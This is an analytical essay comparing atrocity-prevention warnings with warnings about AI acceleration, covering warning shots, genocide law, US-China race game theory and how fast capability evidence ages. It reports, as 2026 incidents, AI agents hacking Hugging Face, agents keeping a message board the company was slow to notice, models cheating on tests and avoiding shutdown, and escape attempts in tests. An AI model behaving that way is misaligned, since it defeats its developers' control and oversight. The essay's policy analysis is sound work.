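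Outside the laboratory, the most famous example is the September 2015 photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian boy whose body had washed up on a Turkish beach. In the week after newspapers printed it, average daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees were 55 times as high as in the week before. By the sixth week they had returned to about their earlier level. The photograph appeared alongside heavy news coverage of refugees arriving in Europe, so it may not explain the whole increase. The photograph also did nothing to end the war, which had already killed some 250,000 people.

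A striking image can probably attract attention and money for a few weeks, especially if people can help in a simple way, such as donating. The broader claim that people reliably care more about a named victim than about a statistic has largely not held up, and nobody has shown that such a preference determines how ministers make policy. The lack of visible victims is therefore a smaller handicap for AI warnings than the original experiments suggested.

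### Atrocity warnings also come before the killing

People who give the earliest atrocity warnings can't point to any deaths either. When the Yale lab first warned about El Fasher, the people it hoped to save were still alive. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, also warned of the slaughter there before it began in April 1994.

Foreign governments often fail to act even when the killing has started and the victims are visible. According to Slovic, American military intelligence had satellite photographs of massacre sites two days into the Rwandan genocide. The Security Council then cut the peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270. It later reversed that decision, but reinforcements were only just arriving when the genocide ended, with 800,000 people dead. In El Fasher, RSF fighters filmed themselves killing people, and foreign governments still responded mainly with diplomacy.

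Darfur in the 2000s is harder for Slovic's theory to explain. The evening news programmes of the three main American networks gave the genocide a total of 26 minutes in 2004, so most viewers saw few of its victims. A large protest movement still formed, and in 2007 the Security Council authorised a peacekeeping force. The force came years late, and governments had other reasons for sending it, but the movement suggests that campaigners who already have members and meeting places can achieve a lot without constant pictures of victims.

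People who warn of atrocities have one advantage over people who warn about AI. They can usually name the group in danger, point to earlier massacres by the same perpetrators and introduce officials to survivors. The Yale lab could cite the RSF's killing of the Masalit when it warned about El Fasher. Such a record helps mainly as evidence, because officials can check whether the earlier massacre happened and survivors can describe how the attackers chose whom to kill. No intelligence explosion has happened, so people who warn of one have no such record to cite.

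On the other hand, the danger in an AI warning would also affect the person who receives it. Slovic quotes psychologists who called compassion "a fragile flower, easily crushed by self-concern". A British minister was in no personal danger if El Fasher fell, so acting on the warning required concern for strangers. The same minister would live through an intelligence explosion, along with family, friends and voters. Self-concern could therefore make an AI warning more persuasive, but only if the minister believes the danger is near. Self-concern also gives the minister reasons to want faster AI.

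### People who would lose from a delay

Confronting the UAE over El Fasher had drawbacks for Britain, but no decent government would have counted the massacre itself as a benefit. Faster AI, by contrast, could bring new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Asking a government to slow AI down therefore means asking it to give up, or at least postpone, something it partly wants.

That delay could lead to deaths. Suppose AI at its current pace would soon bring treatments that prevent a million deaths a year, and that slowing AI by three months would delay all of them by three months. About 250,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. The delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people by more than 2.5 percentage points. The rule for acting under uncertainty should count these deaths, along with the money,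 against acting.

The example probably exaggerates the harm. A new drug must go through years of clinical trials, so a three-month wait for a better AI model need not delay the drug by three months. Hospitals and laboratories can also keep using existing models while companies limit how much of their own research they automate. But some of the loss is unavoidable, because a limit would slow the research that produces the better models doctors would like to have next year.

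The people harmed by a delay may also be easier to show on television than the people it would protect. A patient with a fatal illness can explain today what a two-year delay in treatment would mean, but nobody can identify a person whom slower AI research would have saved. If identifiable victims do sway the public, they will often help the case for going faster.

People who want restraint should say exactly what they want to slow and what they would leave alone. A limit on automating AI research threatens fewer benefits than a halt to AI development, and it addresses the cause of acceleration more directly. Those who think superintelligence would kill everyone will find this too modest, and if they are right about the danger, they have a point, since no one would be alive to benefit. But a government that does not share their certainty will want to know what it is giving up.

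### Hoping for a warning shot

Some people hope that a limited AI disaster, or warning shot, will do what visible victims are supposed to do and frighten governments into restraint. To have that effect, it would have to meet several conditions:

- It comes while there is still time to prevent something worse. A severe pandemic, for instance, might keep governments too busy to deal with AI at all.
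- People feel it suddenly. In 2021 a ransomware attack led an American company, Colonial Pipeline, to stop pumping fuel to the south-eastern United States, which caused panic buying and drew in the White House. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little impression outside the security profession.
- People blame AI for it. Scientists may be unable to tell where a virus came from, let alone whether AI helped someone to design it.
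- Afterwards people want less AI development. An AI-assisted cyberattack can just as easily persuade a government to buy more AI for its own defence.
- Somebody has a suitable policy ready for the government to adopt.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that a warning shot will come or that governments would respond well to one. It argues that a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any warning shot would have to come from a much weaker system. Developers could then blame a terrorist for misusing that system, or argue that a smarter model would have refused to help.

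The supplement's main precedent is Covid-19. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Covid killed millions, and scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as the cause. Yet by August 2025 there was no worldwide ban on the riskiest experiments, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding them. This is good evidence that a shock alone is not enough to move people to act, but weaker evidence about a shock with an obvious cause, because scientists still disagree about where Covid came from.

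*Will there be warning shots?* also argues that small incidents reduce concern. It calls this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. People dismiss the first alarm, perhaps correctly, and then pay less attention when a similar but more serious one follows. The first AI system that tries to escape from its servers in a contrived test makes the news, but a later one that tries a little harder is treated as old news.

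A shock can also produce a drastic response to the wrong problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. The supplement cites this as a sign that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were prepared. But the invasion is a worrying model, because officials with a bad plan can exploit a shock just as well.

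### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Despite the Lemoine effect, people reacted when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. Many milder incidents had already happened, including models cheating on tests or trying to avoid being shut down, yet this one still led to OpenAI's pause and gave Amodei a reason to call for a slowdown. But the strongest reactions came mostly from AI researchers and executives who already feared something like it, and the changes they made were voluntary.

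In Britain, the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November was closer to a warning shot for the general public, because it disrupted a service that people use. But the firmest new duty Burnham announced a few days later concerned cybersecurity, not AI development.

The problem is that an event with victims can be poor evidence of acceleration, and good evidence of acceleration may involve no victims:

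| Event | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions | People can do harm with the AI that already exists | Whether AI is speeding up AI research |
| Hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | A developer can lose control of its own agents | How soon much more capable agents will arrive |
| METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled | AI development is speeding up at one leading company | Whether faster development will cause a disaster |

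A campaigner who uses a cyberattack to demand limits on AI research invites the reply that the country needs better cybersecurity, and for that particular attack the reply would be right. Attackers could go on using today's models even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, and perfect cyber defences in every hospital and ministry wouldn't stop companies from automating their research until nobody understood it. The two dangers are connected, though, because faster progress gives attackers better tools and defenders less time to prepare.

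The Hugging Face hack is better evidence for warnings about acceleration. It showed that a leading developer could fail to control the systems it had, which is a good reason not to let those systems build their successors too quickly. But it provides little evidence of how fast that is happening. To judge the speed, governments need other evidence, such as measurements of how much research AI does and how quickly models improve.

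### Pictures, witnesses and waiting

Pictures of victims should play little part in warnings about AI acceleration. No real pictures exist, and invented ones would support the accusation that AI companies and their critics are selling hype. Photographs of people harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack can fairly be used to argue for cybersecurity, but using them to warn about acceleration would mislead people.

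A well-chosen question may do more than a picture to make people give weight to a large number. Moche and colleagues asked some participants how much they would give to buy a Christmas present for one poor child before asking how much they would give for 20. On average, these participants offered about $90 for the 20 children, compared with $47 from people who were asked only the second question. Someone giving a warning could similarly ask a minister what it would be worth to keep one hospital running through a cyberattack, and then ask about every hospital in the country. Nobody seems to have tried this on ministers, who may be harder to influence than volunteers making hypothetical donations.

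The use of testimony is worth copying from atrocity prevention, though the witnesses would be different. Survivors of a massacre can say what happened and answer questions about it. For AI, the nearest equivalents are engineers who watched agents behave in ways nobody intended and outside evaluators who have worked inside the companies. They are unlikely to arouse much pity, but a parliamentary committee can test what they say, as MPs did with Raymond. An engineer who can say how long the company took to notice its agents' message board would be more useful than another prediction of disaster.

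It would be a serious mistake to conclude from atrocity prevention that we should wait for a shock before acting. Britain's coalition to prevent atrocities in Sudan came too late for the people who died in El Fasher. Governments still respond late to atrocities after many such shocks, and the first large shock from AI might leave no time for a second attempt.

Small incidents can still be useful if somebody finds out why they happened. After a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, which included a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?* criticises AI developers for usually retraining a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. Governments could require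 developers to investigate serious incidents and publish what they find, even when they can't identify the cause. Officials could then learn from an incident even if it frightened nobody.

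## Who can act when the danger is global

A minister who wants to act on a warning still needs someone to act against and the right to do so. Atrocities usually happen in one country, and governments elsewhere are safe enough to choose whether to intervene. The law on preventing genocide developed around that situation. In an intelligence explosion, no government would be a safe outsider, and the two governments with the most power over leading AI developers, the United States and China, are each other's main rivals.

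### The duty to prevent genocide

The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges states to prevent genocide as well as punish it, but for decades it was unclear what prevention required. *The “Capacity to Influence”, State Responsibility, and the Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the legal scholar William Schabas, who did not find "the slightest clue" in the drafters' debates.

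In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. The Court found no proof that Serbia had ordered or controlled the killing, so it had to decide whether Serbia should have tried to stop it.

The Court held that the duty begins "at the instant that the State learns of, or should normally have learned of," a serious risk of genocide, even if the state is not certain. From then on, the state must use all the means reasonably available to it within international law, so the duty does not authorise invasion. The Court expects more from a state that has more influence over the likely killers through proximity or political and other ties. The state must try to prevent the genocide but does not have to succeed. It cannot defend itself by proving that its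 own efforts would have failed, because several states making the same effort might have succeeded together.

Serbia failed this test. It was funding the Bosnian Serbs and paying some of their officers. The judges found no proof that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, but they could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and they did nothing.

Raymond says the Foreign Office wanted certainty from the Yale lab about El Fasher, but the Court's threshold is lower. If a court decides that the RSF committed genocide there, Britain's duty may have begun as early as July 2023, when the lab first briefed British diplomats. If Raymond is right that the RSF's main backer was the UAE, the UAE would be in a position more like Serbia's.

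In practice the duty is weak. A state breaches it only if genocide happens, so a government that ignores a warning breaks no law if no genocide follows. Forlati points out in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that the International Court of Justice held states responsible only for manifest failures. *Bystanders No More* (2026), a law review article, still describes parts of the duty as uncertain. In an opinion published with the Court's judgment, Judge Ranjeva doubted whether examining one state at a time was adequate for a duty that many states share.

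Enforcement is weaker still. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure, because nobody could show that Serbian efforts would have prevented the massacre. In 2025 Sudan sued the UAE under the same convention, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the accusations were true. The UAE had joined the convention with a reservation that kept such disputes out of the Court.

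### The responsibility to protect and the veto

Alongside this legal duty, governments have a political commitment, the responsibility to protect, which they unanimously accepted at the UN's 2005 World Summit. *Responding to Genocide* (Lupel and Verdeja, 2013) explains its three pillars. Each state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should help it to do so. If a state is manifestly failing to protect its population, other states should respond through the UN in a timely and decisive way, with military force as a last resort.

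Using force generally requires approval from the UN Security Council, where nine of the 15 members must vote in favour and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto. Russia vetoed the resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians. Regional organisations can apply pressure without the Council, and they often have closer ties to the government concerned, but those ties can also lead them to shield it. Lupel and Verdeja give the example of the Arab League, which backed Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, after the International Criminal Court indicted him in 2009.

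The veto would be an even greater obstacle for AI. Russia was blocking action in another country's war, whereas the United States and China could each veto a measure against themselves. The responsibility to protect also covers only four crimes: genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. A company that accidentally lost control of an AI system could cause more deaths than any massacre without committing any of these crimes.

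Countries outside an atrocity are usually safe, though refugees and fighting can cross borders. In an intelligence explosion, any government asked for help would also be in danger.

### No comparable duty for AI

The Court was interpreting one treaty, and it expressly left open whether states have any general duty to prevent serious wrongs by others. A duty to prevent a dangerous intelligence explosion would need another basis, and the existing candidates fall short:

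- Under customary international law, a state may not knowingly let people use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The Court has also held that states must take care to prevent significant environmental damage across borders. A government that knew a company was about to lose control of a dangerous AI system would arguably break the law by doing nothing. But this argument is untested, and it applies to the country where the company works, not to every government that learns of the risk.
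- The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI asks its parties to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties fall on companies, not on governments that receive a warning.

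The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI's risks, but have not agreed to act on them. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that night, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

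No current agreement appears to oblige a government to act when it learns of a serious risk from AI acceleration. When Burnham received the AI Security Institute's letter, he had political reasons to respond but no international duty to do so. He would have had such a duty if the letter had warned of genocide.

A future treaty on AI could usefully copy the Court's threshold of serious risk and its rule that a state can't excuse itself by claiming that its own efforts would not have been enough. But the treaty should not make a breach depend on the disaster happening, because after the worst kind of intelligence explosion there might be no court left to hear the case.

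### A rescue that nobody pays for

Outsiders who are safe may ignore even a perfect warning. In a simple game, governments A and B are both safe. Each values a rescue at 3, whoever carries it out, but must give up 5 to carry one out itself. The payoffs in this game and the next are illustrative.

| Payoffs to A and B | B rescues | B stands by |
|---|---|---|
| A rescues | −2, −2 | −2, 3 |
| A stands by | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

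If A rescues, A gets −2 whatever B does. If A stands by, A gets 3 when B rescues and 0 when B doesn't, so A does better by standing by. B faces the same choice, so neither acts.

Better forecasting would not change this. If A thought a massacre was 50% likely, the rescue would be worth 1.5 to it. A warning that made A certain would raise this to 3, which is still less than the cost of 5. Yet the two governments together value the rescue at 6. If they could bind themselves to split the cost, each would pay 2.5 and end up 0.5 better off. The people in danger, who have no say in the decision, would presumably value the rescue far more than either government does.

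### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Now take two rival states that both host leading AI developers. Each can restrain AI acceleration or race.

| Outcome | Payoffs before the warning | Payoffs after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one races | Racer 4, restrainer 0 | Racer 2, restrainer 0 |

Before the warning, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint.

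Suppose a credible warning then convinces both governments that a state racing alone could easily lose control of what it builds, which cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. Each state now does better by restraining if its rival does, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence would be one.

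The result depends on how much each side trusts the other. If q is the probability that the rival will restrain, restraint is the better choice when

3q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above 50%. Inspectors who could reliably confirm that the rival was complying would push q close to 100%. Before the warning, even complete trust would not have been enough, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint could get 4 by cheating.

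A realistic warning would also lower the other payoffs that involve racing, since a disaster would harm both states. This doesn't necessarily change the threshold, which is still 50% if the warning lowers every payoff in which either state races by 2.

But if only one government believes the warning, both will race. The unconvinced government still expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, so it races. The convinced government then gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining, so it races too. In atrocity prevention, persuading one capable government can be enough to save lives. People who warn about AI acceleration need to persuade both the Chinese and US governments, and each government needs to know that the other is persuaded.

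### Is political will what is missing?

A common explanation for the warning-response gap is that governments lack political will. Lupel and Verdeja say one of the main obstacles is unwillingness to take risks or commit resources for people in far-off lands. This explanation fits the rescue game, where A would act alone if a public campaign raised the value A puts on the rescue from 3 to 6. It also partly fits El Fasher, where serious protection would have required substantial risks or resources.

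A lack of will can be made to explain almost any failure, because it is easy to infer from a government's inaction and then use to explain the same inaction. In the rescue game, both governments care, and together they care enough to justify a rescue, but they have no way to share the burden. Some governments may want the attackers to win. Others may be willing to act but unable to get permission, as with the resolution Russia vetoed, and a campaign to make the British public care more would do little about a Russian veto.

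The explanation is wrong in a more basic way for AI acceleration. In the race game, both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but they race anyway. If their leaders cared twice as much about the outcome, every payoff would double and racing would still be the better choice. A state would get 8 from racing and 6 from restraint if its rival restrains, and 2 from racing and 0 from restraint if its rival races. Restraint becomes possible when leaders change their minds about what winning would bring and can check what the other side is doing.

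Political will still matters for measures that do not depend on what a rival does. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek common international safeguards before introducing dedicated AI legislation. That order makes sense for a limit on the speed of development, because a limit in Britain alone could send the work elsewhere. Britain has less reason to wait before giving the AI Security Institute a legal right to examine models, which it could do now with little harm to its competitiveness. Its inspectors would then have useful experience by the time they were needed for an international agreement.

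### "The Chinese won't pause"

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against restraint on 8 September 2026, while researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly asking someone to slow them down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

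One claim is that China will race whatever the United States does. In that case q, the probability of Chinese restraint, is zero, and restraint loses in every version of the race game. The other claim is that falling behind would be a catastrophe. If we represent this by lowering the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to −3, the confidence in Chinese restraint needed to justify American restraint rises from 50% to 80%, even after the warning. An American government that was 70% confident would then be right to race.

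Katzke and Futerman want cooperation, but one of their examples supports Bessent. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control and threatening human survival. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and that this would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they consider both endings equally bad, they will choose the 10% risk, even if they fully believe the warning about extinction.

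In the same example, restraint would become the safer choice for the United States if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, or if evidence showed that the risk of losing control was above 20%. In the second case, the United States should hold back even without a promise from China, because its own project would endanger it more than China's would.

Bessent's claim about China is open to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. Their assessment of China covers only its present behaviour, and an American pause could tempt China to try to overtake. But a leading country can pause without falling behind if the pause is shorter than its lead.

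Bessent's argument is also about one country pausing alone, so it does not rule out a pause that both countries can verify. He has since helped set up the talks where they could discuss one. According to EconoTimes, he describes the dialogue as a way to manage shared risks but acknowledges that the two countries' interests may diverge. The United States could test his claim by offering China a specific limit with inspections on both sides, since an actual refusal would be much better evidence than a predicted one.

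### The case for agreement

Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. A country would race because it expected the first superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of that advantage would give its rivals reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat any army would also threaten its own country if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. Someone who expects more modest benefits from AI avoids this argument, but has much less reason to say that nothing matters except winning the race.

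A recent economic model suggests that a shared rule could make catastrophe much less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%, because safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive.

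The companies race because each one gains the full benefit of arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If one company slows down, the others slow down by less. In the model, competition for the prize accounts for most of the extra risk when Gan removes that competition first, and for a smaller share when he first removes the companies' neglect of shared danger. This suggests that much of the extra risk would remain if companies were warned about the danger but still gained as much by winning.

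These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project example, and the model leaves out what customers would lose from a delay. The common rule is also far stricter than it may sound. The companies' computing power keeps growing, so halving the share they use to make AI more capable extends the period only from 18 months to 22. By Gan's formula, extending it to 69 months requires cutting that share from 50% to about 0.06%. That is close to a ban on such research and much harder to negotiate than Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days.

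No authority can impose a common rule on the United States and China as a government can on companies within its borders, so the two countries would have to agree on one and then check on each other. Companies are automating AI research with the same kinds of models and data centres that serve their customers. This casts doubt on the optimism of Katzke and Futerman about checking, which rests on their expectation that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its construction and electricity use, but would need access to its records to know whether it was being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, but hidden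 capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

Limited agreements are more likely in the near future. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. This does not slow AI research, but it shows that the two governments can reach an agreement while competing. A sensible next step would be to decide which incidents each side must report. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. A verified limit on automated AI research still seems some way off, because neither government has publicly proposed the inspections it would need.

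### Intervention, sanctions, coalitions and conscience

Military intervention is a poor tool to borrow from atrocity prevention. Peacekeepers can protect a city from a militia, but an attack on data centres in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, could start a war as deadly as the disaster it was meant to prevent. The second pillar of the responsibility to protect, under which states help one another meet their obligations, is more useful. Countries with experienced AI evaluators could train inspectors for countries without such evaluators, and could test inspection methods on their own data centres first.

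Sanctions could work if both sides agreed on them in advance. A penalty of 2 would cut a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, just as the warning does, even if its leaders did not believe the warning. Countries such as the Netherlands and Japan could help impose it, because chipmakers depend on equipment from companies there. Export controls that one rival imposes just to stay ahead may slow the other country, but they also give it reason to think that any talk of safety is a trick.

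A coalition can help protect people from atrocities without the perpetrator's consent, for example by evacuating them or cutting off weapons, but it can do little to restrain AI acceleration unless the countries with the leading developers join. The Manchester Compact therefore needs both the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham is presenting Britain as an honest broker. That role is realistic for a country with expertise in testing AI and little power over the two main rivals, although China may not see a close American ally as neutral.

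Appeals to conscience suit the rescue game because a government that comes to care more may pay for the rescue itself. In a race, they ask each competitor to accept the payoff from holding back alone. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. In December, after a meeting with King Charles, several developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Such pledges would be worth more if the signatories asked their governments to make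 them compulsory for every competitor.

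## How much time a warning gives

A government with the authority to act on a warning still needs time to use it. People often say that AI moves faster than older dangers, but "faster" could refer to any of three intervals:

- from the first usable warning to the start of the crisis
- from the start of the crisis until most of the harm has happened
- from the warning to an institution's decision

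### Rwanda, El Fasher and AI

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the UN commander in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant who had orders to register every Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected that the purpose was extermination, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. Dallaire planned to raid a weapons cache within 36 hours, but UN headquarters forbade it within a day. The genocide began 12 weeks later. Alan Kuperman has estimated that about 250,000 Tutsi died in just over two weeks. The Security Council authorised a larger force on 17 May, 18 weeks after the cable, when much of the killing was over.

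The first warning about El Fasher came 27 months before the city fell, but once the RSF was inside, it killed at least 6,000 people in six days. Lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the moment when prevention is no longer possible, depends on the protective measure. In July 2023 Raymond told the Security Council that it had only four months to get troops into place before the roads dried out. Helping people leave remained possible for much longer, until the RSF finished an earthen wall around the city.

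I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion about 60 years ago, so AI acceleration has had a longer period of general warning than either massacre. Governments could do little with a warning that vague. Amodei's essay of September 2026 was easier to act on because it gave a time frame of six to twelve months for the particular disaster he feared.

| Interval | Rwanda | El Fasher | AI acceleration so far |
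|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warning to crisis | 12 weeks | 27 months | No crisis yet |
| Start of crisis to most of the harm | A few weeks | Days or weeks, after an 18-month siege | Unknown |
| Warning to decision | A day to forbid the raid, 18 weeks to authorise more troops | 11 months to a Security Council demand; nobody sent a force | Days or weeks for a company to pause, usually a year or more for a law |

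An atrocity can therefore unfold faster than AI progress, although the usual contrast is between slow atrocities and fast AI. In Chan and colleagues' model, AI progress takes about 17 months to reach ten times today's pace. A single training run can last three months, nearly as long as the Rwandan genocide. The later stages of an intelligence explosion could be far quicker, but the early stages would probably give officials more time than Dallaire had once the killing started.

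### How evidence goes out of date

The more important difference is that the danger from AI changes more while officials deliberate. In 2025, a British official could still have learned from the Yale lab's 2023 assessment of El Fasher who was in danger and from whom. An assessment of the best AI models can be badly out of date within months.

If something doubles at a steady rate, it grows during a delay by a factor of

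2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold (2^(12 ÷ 3.6)) during a 12-month delay, and about 180-fold (2^7.5) over the 27 months between the first El Fasher warning and the city's fall.

AI time horizons grow noticeably in the time a careful evaluation takes. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, during which horizons at the frontier grow by up to 9%. At the measured rate, they grow by about 60% in the 11 weeks that METR's assessment of Anthropic took. When METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold, it was describing the company's models of 15 July. Time horizons would have doubled between those dates at the same rate.

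Forecasts also go out of date. METR's original time horizon paper, published in March 2025, extrapolated that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2030. In January 2026, one of its main authors still counted that date among the paper's most important results (METR, 2026). At the current rate, models will reach month-long tasks around September 2027.

Legal thresholds have the same problem. Suppose a legislature decides now to require inspections of any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, nearly four times the best public figure. If the law takes a year to come into force, models will pass the threshold after about seven months and reach about 270 hours by the time inspections begin.

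### Time horizon is not danger

A tenfold rise in time horizon does not make AI ten times as dangerous. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight than on software tasks. Some work is worth automating only when AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so succeeding half the time is not enough. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work AI can take over, because when AI fails less often, its failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

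Danger also depends on defences and on who has access to the model. A model with a tenfold longer horizon might add little to the risk of a biological attack if the attacker still lacks laboratory skills, or a great deal if it removes the last obstacle. The growth formula estimates how out of date a test result is likely to be, but a government still has to find out whether newer models can do anything more dangerous.

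The trend could also change. METR originally estimated a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, but horizons then grew about sixfold in nine months. Part of that acceleration may come from companies shifting computing power into training on tasks that a computer can check, and they cannot keep increasing that share forever. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where such checking is easy, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI also grew more slowly. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, an error that would change the doubling time itself.

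The curve might instead become steeper. AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which an ordinary exponential curve never reaches. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Officials should probably plan for the current rate and check every few months whether it still holds.

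### How quickly institutions respond

Examples from California, New York and China show how long it can take to introduce rules for advanced AI. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, became law that September and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and signed in December, and it takes effect in January 2027. A Chinese standards committee released a draft guide to emergencies involving generative AI in December 2024 and the final version nine months later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives most of these dates.

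The table gives the growth in time horizon over each of these periods at the current doubling time and at the older, slower one.

| Response or delay | Time taken | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | 11 days | 1.07 times | 1.04 times |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| China's emergency guide, draft to final version | 9 months | 5.7 times | 2.6 times |
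| SB 53, introduction to force | 12 months | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| RAISE Act, introduction to force | 22 months | 69 times | 10 times |
| El Fasher, first warning to fall | 27 months | 180 times | 18 times |

Even at the slower rate, the models that New York's law covers when it takes effect could have time horizons ten times as long as those of the models its sponsors knew. SB 53 itself passed more quickly, but California took nearly two years counting from its first attempt, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

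Peacekeeping can be just as slow. Ten weeks after the Security Council authorised up to 5,500 troops for Rwanda, only about 550 were there. In East Timor in 1999, by contrast, an Australian-led force landed five days after the Council approved it, because Australia had troops ready nearby and was willing to lead. Such delays lead to more deaths and may give attackers time to bring in more weapons, but a militia does not usually become ten times as capable in the year it takes to assemble a peacekeeping force.

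### OpenAI's 11-day pause

A company can stop its own work much sooner than a government can pass a law. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI announced new procedures for alerts about its models' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they had to pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

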